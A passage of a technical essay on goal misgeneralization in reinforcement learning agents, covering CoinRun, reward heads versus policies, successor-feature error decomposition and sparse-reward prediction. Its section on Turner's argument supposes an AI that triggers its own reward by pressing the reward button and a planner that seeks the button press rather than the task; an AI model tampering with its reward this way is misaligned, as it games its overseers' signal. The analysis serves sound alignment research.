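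The CoinRun agent may not meet the first condition. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) took a PPO agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand wall, and let it ask an expert agent for its next move when it was unsure. It mostly asked at the wall, often after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it reached the coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was what had changed from training.

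To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. The first received the game image. It called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The second received only the features from the second-to-last layer of the original agent's network. It called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% of the time without one, and tended to call it near ledges, where many of the coins were. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

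If they are right, the agent ran past the coin because the part of the network that chose its actions had no information about it. From outside, this missing knowledge looks just like a wrong goal. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, whether this counts as a wrong goal would depend on how quickly a trained agent could learn to collect coins. The 2% result doesn't settle that, because those agents trained with randomly placed coins.

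The evidence that the network doesn't represent the coin is indirect. The second controller may have relied on ledges because they were an easier cue, and earlier layers may encode the coin before later layers discard it. When Langosco and colleagues mapped which pixels affected the value head's output, the coin occasionally stood out, though the wall mattered at least as much.

The same doubt applies to model-based agents, to a degree that depends on how they are trained. Dreamer usually learns its hidden state partly by reconstructing the image, which favors encoding the coin even if the coin's position never helps to predict reward. The effect may be weak, because a small coin covers few pixels and omitting it adds little to the reconstruction error. MuZero doesn't reconstruct anything, so if the wall predicts reward, value and policy as well as the coin does, the coin can disappear from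 the hidden state. The reward head would then fail at test because the hidden state lacks the coin's position, and it would be a mistake to count that failure as evidence about goals alone.

### Four combinations of prediction and behaviour

The corridor provides an example of each way a reward head and an agent's behaviour can be right or wrong. At test, the coin is again on square 0, and the agent starts on square 5.

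| | Behaviour right | Behaviour wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward head right** | A planner's head has learned that touching the coin pays. The agent walks left to the coin. | A Dreamer-style agent's head has learned the same rule, but its policy has learned to walk right. The agent walks to the wall. |
| **Reward head wrong** | A planner's head predicts 3 instead of 10 for touching the coin, and 0 elsewhere. The agent still walks left to the coin. | A planner's head has learned that arriving at square 10 pays. The agent walks to the wall. |

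The top-right case can easily arise. In training, every route to the coin goes right, so a policy that always goes right earns as much reward as any other, whichever rule the reward head has learned. At test time, the head correctly predicts the reward for the coin, but the policy doesn't use that prediction.

Several published failures look like this case, although the agents in them had no separate reward head. In one of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only the chests give reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the trained agents went out of their way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. The agents had picked up many keys in training without being rewarded for it, so a reward head trained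 on the same experience would have had ample evidence that keys give no reward.

Shah and colleagues report a similar failure in a game where apples give reward, monsters take it away, and shields protect against monsters. They trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although it had never been rewarded for collecting a shield. In another example, an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order learned to follow a bot that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a bot that went the wrong way, the agent followed it and kept receiving negative rewards. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had accurate information about reward but didn't act on it.

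In the bottom-left case, the reward head predicts a reward of 3 for the coin instead of 10, a squared error of 49, but the error doesn't change the order of the plans. Walking to the coin has a predicted return of 0.99⁴ × 3, or 2.88, and plans that never reach it have zero. A much smaller error can do more harm. If the head predicts the coin's reward correctly but predicts 0.2 instead of 0 for every other step, the squared error on those steps is only 0.04. Walking to the coin, which ends the episode, then has a predicted return of 10.39, while pacing back and forth forever has 0.2 / (1 − 0.99), or 20, so a planner that looks far enough ahead will never touch the coin.

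Even in the bottom-right cell of the table, the reward head need not be the cause of the agent's behaviour. It is the cause in the planner, which would turn left if someone corrected the head. But a Dreamer-style agent whose head and policy had both learned to favour the wall would be in the same cell, and correcting its head after training would not change its behaviour. The asymmetry thesis is about behaviour, which the columns show, whereas reward-head error only determines an agent's row.

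### Whether agents optimize reward at all

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't usually produce reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that reliably choose reward over completing the task when they can't have both. During training, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so they are more likely to run again in similar situations. This can happen even if the agent neither represents reward nor wants it.

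Turner's example is an AI that learns to put trash in a trash can because a person presses a reward button each time it does so. The rewards strengthen its tendencies to notice trash and pick it up. Later the AI may work out that it could trigger the reward by pressing the button itself. But no reward ever followed a thought about the button, and its learned tendencies are about trash, so Turner sees no reason for it to try to press the button.

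One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in the environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. The same applies to the coin and the wall. Turner's account fits Langosco's agents well, since their policies acquired a habit of going right.

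Those agents are also the kind the essay is about. In 2023 Turner added a note that it addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, although he also writes that he thinks the key lessons apply more generally. He makes an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximize reward.

PlaNet is a practical exception. Its search selects plans solely to maximize predicted reward, so the reward head's output serves as its objective. A participant in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's claim, makes a similar argument about AlphaZero, the board-game program that preceded MuZero. AlphaZero's search selects moves that maximize an estimate of the chance of winning, and its reward function rewards winning.

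Another reply in that discussion is that model-free training can produce an agent whose behaviour depends on current reward. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network without inputs learns to choose left, and keeps choosing left if the levers are then swapped. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input and trains on many such swaps can learn to switch after a few failures, and it still does so when its weights are frozen. It has no reward head, so the absence of one doesn't prove that an agent is indifferent to reward.

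A planner like PlaNet maximizes predicted reward, which may differ from the reward it receives. Suppose we train it on the trash task, and in all its data the trash lands in the can just before the person presses the button. The reward head could fit this data by learning to predict reward either when trash is in the can or when the button is pressed. With the first rule, the planner will put trash in the can without trying to get the button pressed. With the second, it will look for ways to get the button pressed, with or without the trash. For this agent, the answer to Turner's question about which correlate of reward the agent ends up pursuing depends on what its reward head has learned.

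*Two notions of a goal* separates the success metric that training uses to adjust an agent from the target states that the agent steers towards. After training, only the steering remains. A frozen Dreamer or PPO agent chooses actions with its policy, so an error in a reward head doesn't change what it does. PlaNet chooses actions using a learned copy of the success metric, so an error in the copy is also an error in the agent's objective. MuZero and TD-MPC2 fall in between, because they plan using a sum of predicted reward and estimated value. With a short horizon, most of that sum can come from the value head, whose output also depends on what the agent is likely to do and what will happen as a result.

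## Separating knowledge from objective inside a value estimate

A value head can be wrong because the agent expects the wrong events or because it misjudges how much reward those events bring. Only the second mistake is evidence of a flaw in the agent's objective. For agents of a certain design, some short algebra separates the two mistakes.

### From visits to successor features

In the same corridor, a policy that always steps right takes the agent from square 5 to square 6 in one step and to square 10 in five. Each arrival counts as 1, multiplied by the discount factor γ for every step after the first. With γ = 0.974, chosen here to give round numbers, the counts for squares 6 to 10 are 1, 0.974, 0.949, 0.924 and 0.90, and every other square gets 0. The policy's value from square 5 is the sum of each square's count times the reward for arriving there. This is 0.90 with a coin worth 1 on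 square 10, and 0 if the coin is on square 0 instead. The counts are the same in both cases because they depend only on where the agent goes.

A successor representation is a table that lists, for every pair of states, how many times an agent starting in one can expect to visit the other. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, showed on a navigation task that an agent can learn this table with the same bootstrapping methods that train value heads. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains how to calculate value from the table by multiplying the expected visits to each state by the reward there and summing over all states.

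Most environments have far too many states for a table. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore count features instead. A feature list φ describes what happened on a step. In the corridor it can have two entries, one that equals 1 when the agent touches the coin and one that equals 1 when it arrives at the right-hand wall. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = w·φ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding. If only the coin pays, the weights are w = (1, 0). The value of policy π from state s is then

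V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

= E[w·φ₁ + γ w·φ₂ + γ² w·φ₃ + …]

= w·E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

= w·ψ(s)

where E is the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows π. The weights never change, so they can move outside the average. What remains inside, ψ, is the list of successor features, the discounted amount of each feature that the agent should expect.

An agent built this way can learn ŵ, its estimate of the weights, by regression on observed rewards, much as a reward head learns. It can learn ψ̂, its estimate of the successor features, as a value head learns, using the target φ(s′) + γψ̂(s′). When only the reward function changes, the agent has to relearn only the weights.

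### Three parts of a value error

The agent's estimate of value is V̂ = ψ̂·ŵ. Write ψ̂ as ψ + (ψ̂ − ψ) and ŵ as w + (ŵ − w), multiply out, and subtract the true value ψ·w. The error is

V̂ − V = (ψ̂ − ψ)·w + ψ·(ŵ − w) + (ψ̂ − ψ)·(ŵ − w)

The first term, the knowledge term, is the error the agent would make with the right weights and wrong predictions of events. The second, the objective term, is the error it would make with perfect predictions and wrong weights. The last, the interaction term, is zero unless both the predictions and the weights are wrong.

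In the corridor, put the coin on square 0 and end the attempt when the agent reaches either end. For the policy that goes right from square 5, the true successor features are (0, 0.9), because the agent reaches the wall and never touches the coin. The true value is therefore 0. Here are three agents that overestimate it:

| Learned successor features | Learned weights | Estimated value | Knowledge term | Objective term | Interaction term |
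|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.9), correct | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| (0.45, 0.9) | (1, 0), correct | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.45, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.675 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.225 |

The agent in the first row predicts exactly where it will end up but wrongly gives the wall half the credit for past rewards. Training with the coin always at the wall can easily produce that mistake, because any two weights for the coin and the wall that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero raises both weights equally and stops at 0.5 each. The agent in the second row correctly assigns reward only to the coin, but it predicts that it will find a coin at the wall about half the time.

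Measuring only the value head would give an error of 0.45 in both cases, but the two agents may behave differently. The true successor features for going left are (0.9, 0). If both agents predict these correctly, the first estimates the value of going left at 0.45 and has no preference between the two ends, while the second estimates it at 0.9 and fetches the coin.

A value estimate can be accurate even when the objective and the world knowledge behind it are both wrong. If the coin is worth 1 and the true discounted contact with it after going left is 0.9, then going left is worth 0.9. An agent that values the coin at 2 but predicts discounted contact of only 0.45 will reach the same estimate, since 0.45 × 2 = 0.9.

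The interaction term makes it hard to say whether knowledge or the objective contributes more to the error. In the third row, the term is negative because the agent's mistaken expectation of a coin adds less error when the agent also undervalues coins. If we add the interaction to the knowledge term, knowledge accounts for 0.225 of the error and the objective for 0.45. If we add it to the objective term instead, knowledge accounts for 0.45 and the objective for 0.225. Neither allocation is algebraically preferable, so it is better to report all three terms.

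As with a reward head, the weights ŵ deserve the name "objective" only if the agent uses them to choose actions.

### How the choice of features changes the answer

An invertible linear change of features does not change any of the three terms, as long as the weights are adjusted to give the same rewards, because the change in ψ and the change in w cancel. For example, if we replace the features (coin, wall) with their sum and difference, the successor features for going right become (0.9, −0.9), the true weights become (0.5, 0.5), and the mistaken weights become (0.5, 0). The objective term is 0.9 × 0 + (−0.9) × (−0.5), which is 0.45 again. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) relies on this freedom to change features when it assumes, without loss of generality, that they are in a convenient form.

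The raw sizes of the two errors do change with the switch to sums and differences. For the agent in the third row of the table, the Euclidean length of the weight error is 0.71 before the switch and 0.50 after it, while that of the successor-feature error goes from 0.45 to 0.64. So the weights look worse than the successor features before the switch and better after it, although the agent is the same. Comparisons of the two parts should therefore use their effects on value.

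Other choices of features make the split useless. Barreto and colleagues point out that the equation r = w·φ doesn't restrict the reward, because the reward itself can be one of the features. If it is the only feature, its weight is 1 and its successor feature is the value. The knowledge term then contains every error, including errors about what is rewarded. An ordinary value head, like the ones in Dreamer and MuZero, also predicts value directly, with no separate weights to inspect. To divide its error, researchers would have to choose features that describe events and train extra predictors.

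The split also fails when the learned features omit something the reward depends on. Suppose training produces a single feature that equals 1 when the agent reaches either the coin or the wall. A weight of 1 predicts every reward in the training levels. When the coin is on square 0, the agent expects 0.9 from going either way, but only going to the coin earns it. No weight on this feature makes both predictions right, so there is no true w for the objective term to refer to.

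We could use the best available weight instead, but that weight depends on the data. If arrivals at the coin and the wall are equally common, least squares gives a weight of 0.5. If the wall is three times as common, it gives 0.25. For going right, the objective term is 0.45 in the first case and 0.675 in the second, and the rest of the 0.9 error goes into a fourth term for reward that the feature cannot express. The CoinRun agent could be an example, since its network may not have represented the coin at all. It would then lack a concept that both its knowledge and its objective needed.

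*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) proves that an agent can still have performance guarantees on tasks whose rewards the features don't capture exactly. But these guarantees don't show which part of the value estimate caused an error.

### Successor features contain a policy

A more basic limitation of the knowledge term is that successor features depend on the agent's current policy as well as on how the environment responds, as *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes. They predict what will happen if the agent keeps following that policy, which its training objective has usually shaped.

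Suppose an agent learned to go right when the coin was at the wall, and stored successor features for that policy only. It is then told that the coin is on square 0 and that only the coin gives reward. Its weights and its prediction of (0, 0.9) for going right are both correct, and all three error terms are zero. But the only value it can compute from square 5 is 0, even for a single step left followed by its usual policy, so it has no reason to turn around. An agent with a one-step dynamics model could chain five predictions together and find the coin. The stored successor features leave out knowledge that was available in the environment, because the old objective didn't require it.

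Barreto and colleagues' remedy is to store successor features for several policies. Given new weights, the agent evaluates every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value under any of them, a rule they call generalized policy improvement. They prove that the loss compared with the best policy is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × d + ε)

where φ_max is the largest size of the feature list, d is the distance between the new task's weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has an optimal policy, and ε is the largest error in the stored policies' estimated values. Errors in ψ̂ and ŵ both go into ε, so the bound does not separate them.

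The method works well when tasks differ only in reward. In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms, picking up objects whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps, across 250 tasks. The successor-feature agents earned more than twice the average return of a rival method that also reused old policies. One version was given features that predicted reward exactly, and others learned their features from the first 20 tasks. The agents with learned features performed well sooner, possibly because those features were active in more situations, which gave a denser training signal.

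### Changed rewards and changed routes in people

If an agent stores successor features, it should adapt quickly when rewards change and slowly when the routes to them change. Neuroscientists ran two experiments to test whether people show this pattern. In the first, 58 participants each played 20 games. Each game had two chains of three pictures, and each chain ended in a reward. Participants watched the chains and rated which starting picture led to more reward. They then saw only the middle and final pictures. In eight games the two final rewards had swapped places, in eight the links from middle to final pictures had swapped, and in four nothing had changed. Participants then rated the starting pictures again.

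Either swap reverses which starting picture is better. An agent with only stored values would miss both reversals, since it never revisits the start. An agent that plans with a model of single steps would detect both equally well. An agent that relies on successor features would detect the reward swap but miss the link swap, because its stored expectations still connect each starting picture to the old ending. Participants' ratings shifted more after reward swaps than after link swaps (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01), and more after either than in the unchanged games (t(57) = 10.14 and 9.05). They also took longer to respond after link swaps. A mixture of successor features and step-by-step planning fits these results, but neither fits them alone.

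The second experiment, with 88 participants after exclusions, used routes through the rooms of a castle to test whether people just find links harder to learn than rewards. In one condition, participants learned of a large new reward that changed the best choice in a later room. They only had to learn about rewards, but their stored expectations assumed the old choice in that room. Participants were about as likely to change their first move as when the available routes had changed (p = 0.58). After a simple reward change, the odds of switching were 2.2 times those after a change of routes and 1.9 times those after a change of best choice.

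In these experiments, participants adapted their beliefs about reward more easily than their expectations about events. This is the opposite of what the asymmetry thesis would predict, and it results from what the learner stores. But participants saw evidence of every change, so the experiments measured how people update, whereas the thesis is mainly about what a system does before anything corrects it.

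### Measurements in zero-shot agents

A zero-shot reinforcement learning agent trains without knowing which tasks it will face. It is then given a reward function and is expected to perform well without further training or planning. Many such agents learn a family of policies, one for each list of weights z, along with each policy's successor features. At test time, as *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes, researchers supply states labelled with their rewards. The agent estimates z from these samples and runs the matching policy. In principle, that policy is optimal for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features.

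Since the weights come after ψ̂ has been trained, researchers can examine the two parts separately. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the features represent reward exactly, and bounds the agent's loss by the error in its successor features alone. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) call this approximation error and add two other sources of loss. Reward error arises when the features cannot express the reward function, even if the agent knows that function perfectly. Inference error arises when the agent cannot find the best policy for the task, for instance because it stored too few policies.

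They measured all three in a simulated four-room grid with 104 squares, small enough to compute every true quantity exactly. Each feature marked a block of squares. A few large blocks blurred the reward across many squares, and the reward error vanished as the blocks shrank to single squares. But in the methods that learn one predictor for all tasks, the successor-feature error grew with the number of features, and the total error stayed at a similar level. The balance between the two errors therefore depended on how many features the designers chose, even though the environment and tasks stayed the same.

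Di Ventura and colleagues report the approximation error as an error in value, (ψ − ψ̂)·w, which is the knowledge term with its sign reversed. They do this because a grid often has several shortest paths to a goal. Policies that take different paths have different successor features but the same value, so comparing successor features directly would count an arbitrary choice of path as an error.

Another of their findings undermines the label "knowledge" for the successor features, ψ̂. When the test reward was far from the rewards used in training, the methods with one predictor for all tasks had larger approximation errors. These errors were in the successor features, even though the environment's rules had not changed. A new task calls for a new policy, and the predictor had to extrapolate to what would happen under that policy. A researcher who saw ψ̂ fail in this test could easily conclude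 that the agent's world knowledge had failed.

Value estimates can also go wrong without any mistake about rewards. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a forward-backward agent, which is closely related to successor-feature agents and learns to predict the states each policy will visit. The agent has no reward head and no task rewards to predict during training, but its value estimates in a maze still grew as the dataset became smaller and less varied.

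In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) tested the parts of a forward-backward agent separately by adding random noise to its observations of a simulated walking robot. The agent's backward model infers the task from labelled states, and its forward model predicts the long-run results of acting. The agent misidentified the task when only the backward model received noisy observations, and misidentified its situation when only the forward model and policy received them. The two failures can therefore occur separately, but the results don't rank the two parts because the same amount of noise is not equally challenging for both.

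In a further test, Jeen and colleagues kept the tasks the same but changed the physics. They trained agents on simulated bodies with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual values. At the usual values, an agent without memory matched a reference agent trained without this handicap in two of three environments. At twice the usual values, which is outside the training range, it did worse than the reference agent in all three. An agent can therefore lose performance under distribution shift even when its task stays the same.

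Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) report the result most favourable to the asymmetry thesis in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*. They froze the policy networks of four pre-trained zero-shot agents and searched for a better z by trying policies in the environment and observing the true reward. Performance improved by 10% to 40% within a few tens of episodes. The agents so already had better policies than the ones they had selected, which resembles a system with enough skill but a poor grasp of its task.

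But z selects a policy as well as describing a task, so a z that performs better may not describe the reward more accurately. It may instead compensate for flaws in the learned policies. The search results suggest this, because on the simpler simulated bodies two search methods reached similar performance with different values of z, one much further from the starting estimate than the other. If both had been recovering the true weights, they should have found the same z.

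Sikchi and colleagues then investigated why the original choices of z were poor. For three of the agents, they ran a long search for z using either the true reward or the agent's own reconstruction of it, φ·ŵ, on either the original dataset or new experience. Two agents improved by 10% to 15% on the original data even with the reconstructed reward, so part of the problem was imperfect policy training. With the reconstructed reward and new experience, performance sometimes fell below the starting level. The true reward gave better results on both kinds of data.

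Sikchi and colleagues conjecture that the reconstructed reward becomes less accurate in the unfamiliar states that an agent reaches when it explores. If so, a reward predictor is failing under distribution shift, as in the first step of the inference. But the experiment did not test the successor features in the same way, because each search trained a new value estimate from scratch. It also did not establish what made the reconstruction worse. Sikchi and colleagues name two general weaknesses of the method that could contribute: the features may lack information that the reward depends on, and the original dataset may contain too few of the states where the agent earns reward.

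## How sparse reward data weakens the reward predictor

A learned reward function can fail in new states simply because its training data contained few rewarded states. In many tasks, reward is sparse, with nearly every step returning zero. The reward head then receives a less informative training signal per step than the dynamics model does. A control head that learned to predict something unrelated to the task from equally sparse data would have the same disadvantage.

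### Counting the training signal

Many agents observe their environment as a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each step provides 12,288 numbers for the image and one for the reward. If one step in 1,000 brings a non-zero reward, the agent receives about 12.3 million pixel values for every non-zero reward.

That count overstates the gap, because most pixels repeat what other pixels show. Although an image has tens of thousands of pixels, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes that the underlying state has only a few degrees of freedom. If the coin stays in one place, pictures of the corridor differ only in which of the eleven squares the agent occupies. Each picture therefore carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, of information at any resolution. A reward that arrives at random on one step in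 1,000 carries about 0.011 bits per step on average, because nearly every step gives the expected zero. By this measure, the image supplies about 300 times as much information as the reward.

Even that ratio is only a rough guide to how much the dynamics model and the reward head learn. Once the dynamics model has learned what a step left or right does, it learns almost nothing from more walks along the corridor. The reward head also learns something from the zeros, since they mark where there is no reward.

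### Why reward heads miss rare rewards

Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023), in *DreamSmooth*, studied the problem in DreamerV3 on four tasks with sparse rewards:

- In RoboDesk, a simulated robot arm completes three jobs in a fixed order. Each job earns 300, on top of a regular reward that is typically between 0 and 10 per step.
- In Hand, a robot hand turns a block to a series of orientations, and each one earns 300.
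- In Earthmoving, a wheel loader earns rewards for picking up rocks and dumping them in a truck.
- Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 22 achievements that each earn 1 the first time.

In all four tasks, the reward head missed many of the sparse rewards. In RoboDesk, it did not reliably detect that the second job was complete. The agent learned the first job and then got stuck.

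Lee and colleagues suspected that squared error was the cause. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives on the step when a block first touches a bin, and the images just before and after look almost the same. A head that predicts the reward one step late has an error of 1 on the step it missed and 1 on the next step, for a total of 2, while a head that always predicts 0 has a total error of 1. Squared error therefore penalizes getting the reward's timing slightly wrong more than leaving the reward out.

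If the head can't identify which of five steps brings a reward of 1, its best output is 0.2 on each. The total squared error is then 4 × 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.8, compared with 1 for predicting 0 on every step. The five predictions add up to the correct total, so a planner that sums them would lose little. But if such a reward arrives once in 1,000 steps, the improvement of 0.2 averages just 0.0002 per step, so the training signal towards the better predictions is weak.

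DreamSmooth spreads each reward over neighbouring steps before training, without changing the total. With a window of nine steps, a reward of 1 becomes nine rewards of 1/9. A prediction with the right shape but one step late then has a total squared error of 2 × (1/9)², or about 0.025. Predicting 0 throughout has an error of about 0.111, so smoothing makes the late prediction the better of the two.

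With Gaussian smoothing, which spreads each reward over neighbouring steps and gives the closest steps the most, the head predicted most of the sparse rewards. It was more accurate than the original head on 15 of the 19 Crafter achievements that the agents reached. However, Lee and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it exceeded half the target on the exact step, and the smoothed head's target was the smoothed reward. A head that predicted 0.2 on each of five uncertain steps would fail this test if the target were an unsmoothed reward of 1, so the comparison may exaggerate the improvement. The agents also performed significantly better on RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving, which is better evidence that smoothing helped.

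On Crafter, Gaussian smoothing improved reward prediction but lowered the agents' returns. Lee and colleagues suspected that the predictor was expecting rewards the agent had not yet earned, because Gaussian smoothing moves part of each reward to earlier steps. They tested three versions that spread rewards evenly, and the one that moved reward only to later steps performed best.

Squared error can't fully explain the difficulty, because the DreamerV3 agent in these experiments used a classification-style loss, in which the head assigns probabilities to a range of possible rewards and outputs the probability-weighted average. Lee and colleagues also tried squared error and absolute error on RoboDesk, and reward prediction remained difficult with all three. Uncertainty about timing helps explain this. If a reward of 1 is equally likely to fall on any of five indistinguishable steps, the best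 output under the classification loss is 0.2 on each step, the same as under squared error. Under absolute error, the best output is the median, which is 0, and absolute error did significantly worse than the other two losses.

To test whether scarcity was also a cause, the researchers drew half of the training samples from sequences that contained a sparse reward. The agent learned RoboDesk faster than before, but more slowly than with smoothing, so scarcity was part of the problem. Enlarging the reward head from four layers of 768 units to six layers of 1,280 made almost no difference, so its size probably wasn't a cause.

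All of these failures occurred in the environments where the agents had trained, so they don't show how well the predictors generalize. Suppose the corridor agent's reward head has learned to output 0 everywhere. Its squared error on the rewarded step is 100 when the coin is at the right-hand wall and is still 100 when the coin is moved to square 0. The head never learned a rule about reward that could generalize well or badly, so it would be a mistake to infer from the high error that it failed before the dynamics model, or from the unchanged error that it generalized perfectly.

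Averaging the error over all steps can hide a failure on the rare rewarded ones. An error of 100 on one step in 1,000 adds only 0.1 to the average, which may look harmless. Researchers therefore need to check the reward predictor's accuracy on rewarded steps from familiar situations before testing it under distribution shift.

### Balancing the reward and image losses

Redundant pixels may add little information, but they still affect training if the agent's loss sums the error over every pixel. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that the reward loss in DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, was about a hundredth of the image loss. Both losses had equal weight in the usual settings, so image reconstruction dominated the training of the network that the heads share.

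Agents could learn three simulated robot tasks much faster when Ma and colleagues raised the weight of the reward loss from 1 to as much as 100. In one task, the robot had to lift a lever. With the usual weight, the agent's model learned a false association between the robot's movements and the lever's, and it predicted both the lever's motion and the reward incorrectly. Raising the weight to 100 corrected both predictions, so stronger reward training also fixed an error about events in a small part of the image that mattered for the task. But agents that learned only from rewards, without the image loss, did poorly, and their results varied widely.

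HarmonyDream sets the weights automatically. For each loss L it learns a number σ that minimizes

L/σ + ln(1 + σ)

and the weight is 1/σ. A loss that stays at 0.01 gets a weight of about 9.5. Without the added 1, the weight would be 100, and Ma and colleagues found that such large weights could make training unstable. The method raised performance on visual robot tasks by 10 to 69 percentage points. Gains were small on benchmarks with clean images and prominent objects, including Crafter, where DreamerV3 had missed most of the reward sources. A larger weight makes each reward count for more, but it doesn't supply any more rewarded examples or make their timing clearer.

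Designers still balance observation and reward prediction in different ways. In DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues weighted image and reward prediction equally and compressed large values rather than adjusting the weights. Ma and colleagues improved that agent too by adding HarmonyDream. *Simulus* (2025) averages the prediction loss over the pieces of an observation, so having more pieces doesn't automatically increase the total. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) uses HarmonyDream's loss.

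*DexWAC* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) combines two remedies in a model for robot hands. It spreads the reward for success over the steps that led up to it, as in DreamSmooth, and averages the reward error separately over steps with and without reward. If it weights these averages equally, one rewarded step among 999 unrewarded ones accounts for half the weight in the loss.

Agents vary in how much the rest of the network needs reward training. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) reports a Crafter score of 16.2% for an agent that learns to predict its own representations of images. The score fell to 12.7% when the reward head could no longer influence the rest of the network, and to 3.2% without the dense loss for predicting representations. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), a further 30,000 training steps gave much the same results whether or not reward errors could adjust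 the dynamics model. The reward head in such agents depends heavily on features the network learned for other purposes.

### When action labels are scarce

A dynamics model can also lack labels. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to predict Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play. Such a model can learn what usually happens next from video alone, but it needs labels recording the player's actions to learn what a particular key press or mouse movement does.

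The researchers trained versions of the model on all 2,541 hours of video, supplying the actions for 0, 10, 100, 1,000 or all of those hours. Each version then generated 16 steps of video from a given series of actions. The researchers compared the result with the real recording using two measures of image quality: PSNR, which depends on pixel errors, and SSIM, which compares local structure. In the table below, 0% is the score of a model trained without actions, and 100% is the score of a model trained with all of them.

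| Actions supplied in training | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Overworld only, tested in the Nether and the End | 76% | 80% |

The last row comes from a test of generalization. Most of Minecraft takes place in the Overworld, which has forests, deserts and oceans. The Nether and the End are separate regions with different blocks and colours. The model received video from all three but actions only for the Overworld, and it still predicted the effects of actions in the other two fairly well.

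The model had already seen the new regions in unlabelled video, so it only had to connect what it knew about actions to them. This result therefore does not show that world knowledge extends to places the model has never seen. In an earlier trial, a model that had no video of the Nether generated poor predictions there. The 10 hours of actions also provide far more labels than a sparse reward would. At 20 frames per second, they label 720,000 frames, whereas a reward that arrives once in 1,000 frames would occur only 720 times.

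Hafner and colleagues trained the reward head on sparse yes-or-no rewards for 20 Minecraft tasks. They drew half of the training sequences from recordings in which the player completed one of the tasks, much as in the DreamSmooth test of scarcity. They left these sequences out of the dynamics loss, because a model trained on so many successes could predict success too often. They also divided each loss by a running estimate of its typical size, so that no loss dominated just because its numbers were larger.

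Researchers could repeat the action experiment for reward by supplying reward labels only for the Overworld and then testing the reward head in the Nether. If unlabelled video helped the reward head as much as it helped the dynamics model, the failure of a reward head trained without such video would be weak evidence about how well learned goals generalize.

### Learned rewards in unfamiliar scenes

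A reward function built from predictions of events can use dense training data. In *RoboScape-R*, Tang, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained two video models on more than 300,000 simulated robot trajectories. One predicts the results of the robot's actions. The other takes an instruction, such as to put a pepper on a plate, and generates a video of the task until it predicts that the task is done. The last image of that video is the goal. The robot receives a reward when its current image resembles the goal image, and a further reward when the first model predicts that the task is done.

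Tang and colleagues compared this reward with two predictors they had fitted directly to hand-designed rewards. One was a head on the video model's internal features, and the other was a separate small network that read the images. On a successful trajectory in an unfamiliar scene, the reward from the goal image still worked well, the reward head did worse, and the separate network did worst. We would expect this ranking if broad training on video helps a reward function generalize, but the published comparison shows only one trajectory. The fitted predictors also produced worse policies in familiar scenes, so the new scene can't explain all of their weakness.

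Success rates in unfamiliar scenes are also higher, but are weaker evidence about reward prediction. A robot policy trained with the video models succeeded in 84.1% of pick-and-place attempts, compared with 54.5% for one trained in a conventional simulator. The simulator calculated reward from the objects' true positions, so reward-prediction errors did not affect the second policy. Tang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the greater variety of scenes available for training the first policy.

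Some wrong rewards have causes outside the reward predictor. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a video dynamics model that predicts a successful grasp where the real robot misses. A reward classifier can correctly recognize success in the predicted video and still give the policy a false signal, because the error began in the dynamics model. The training labels can also be wrong. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), the reward and value heads learn from labels produced by an existing reward model, which may confuse outcomes that look alike.

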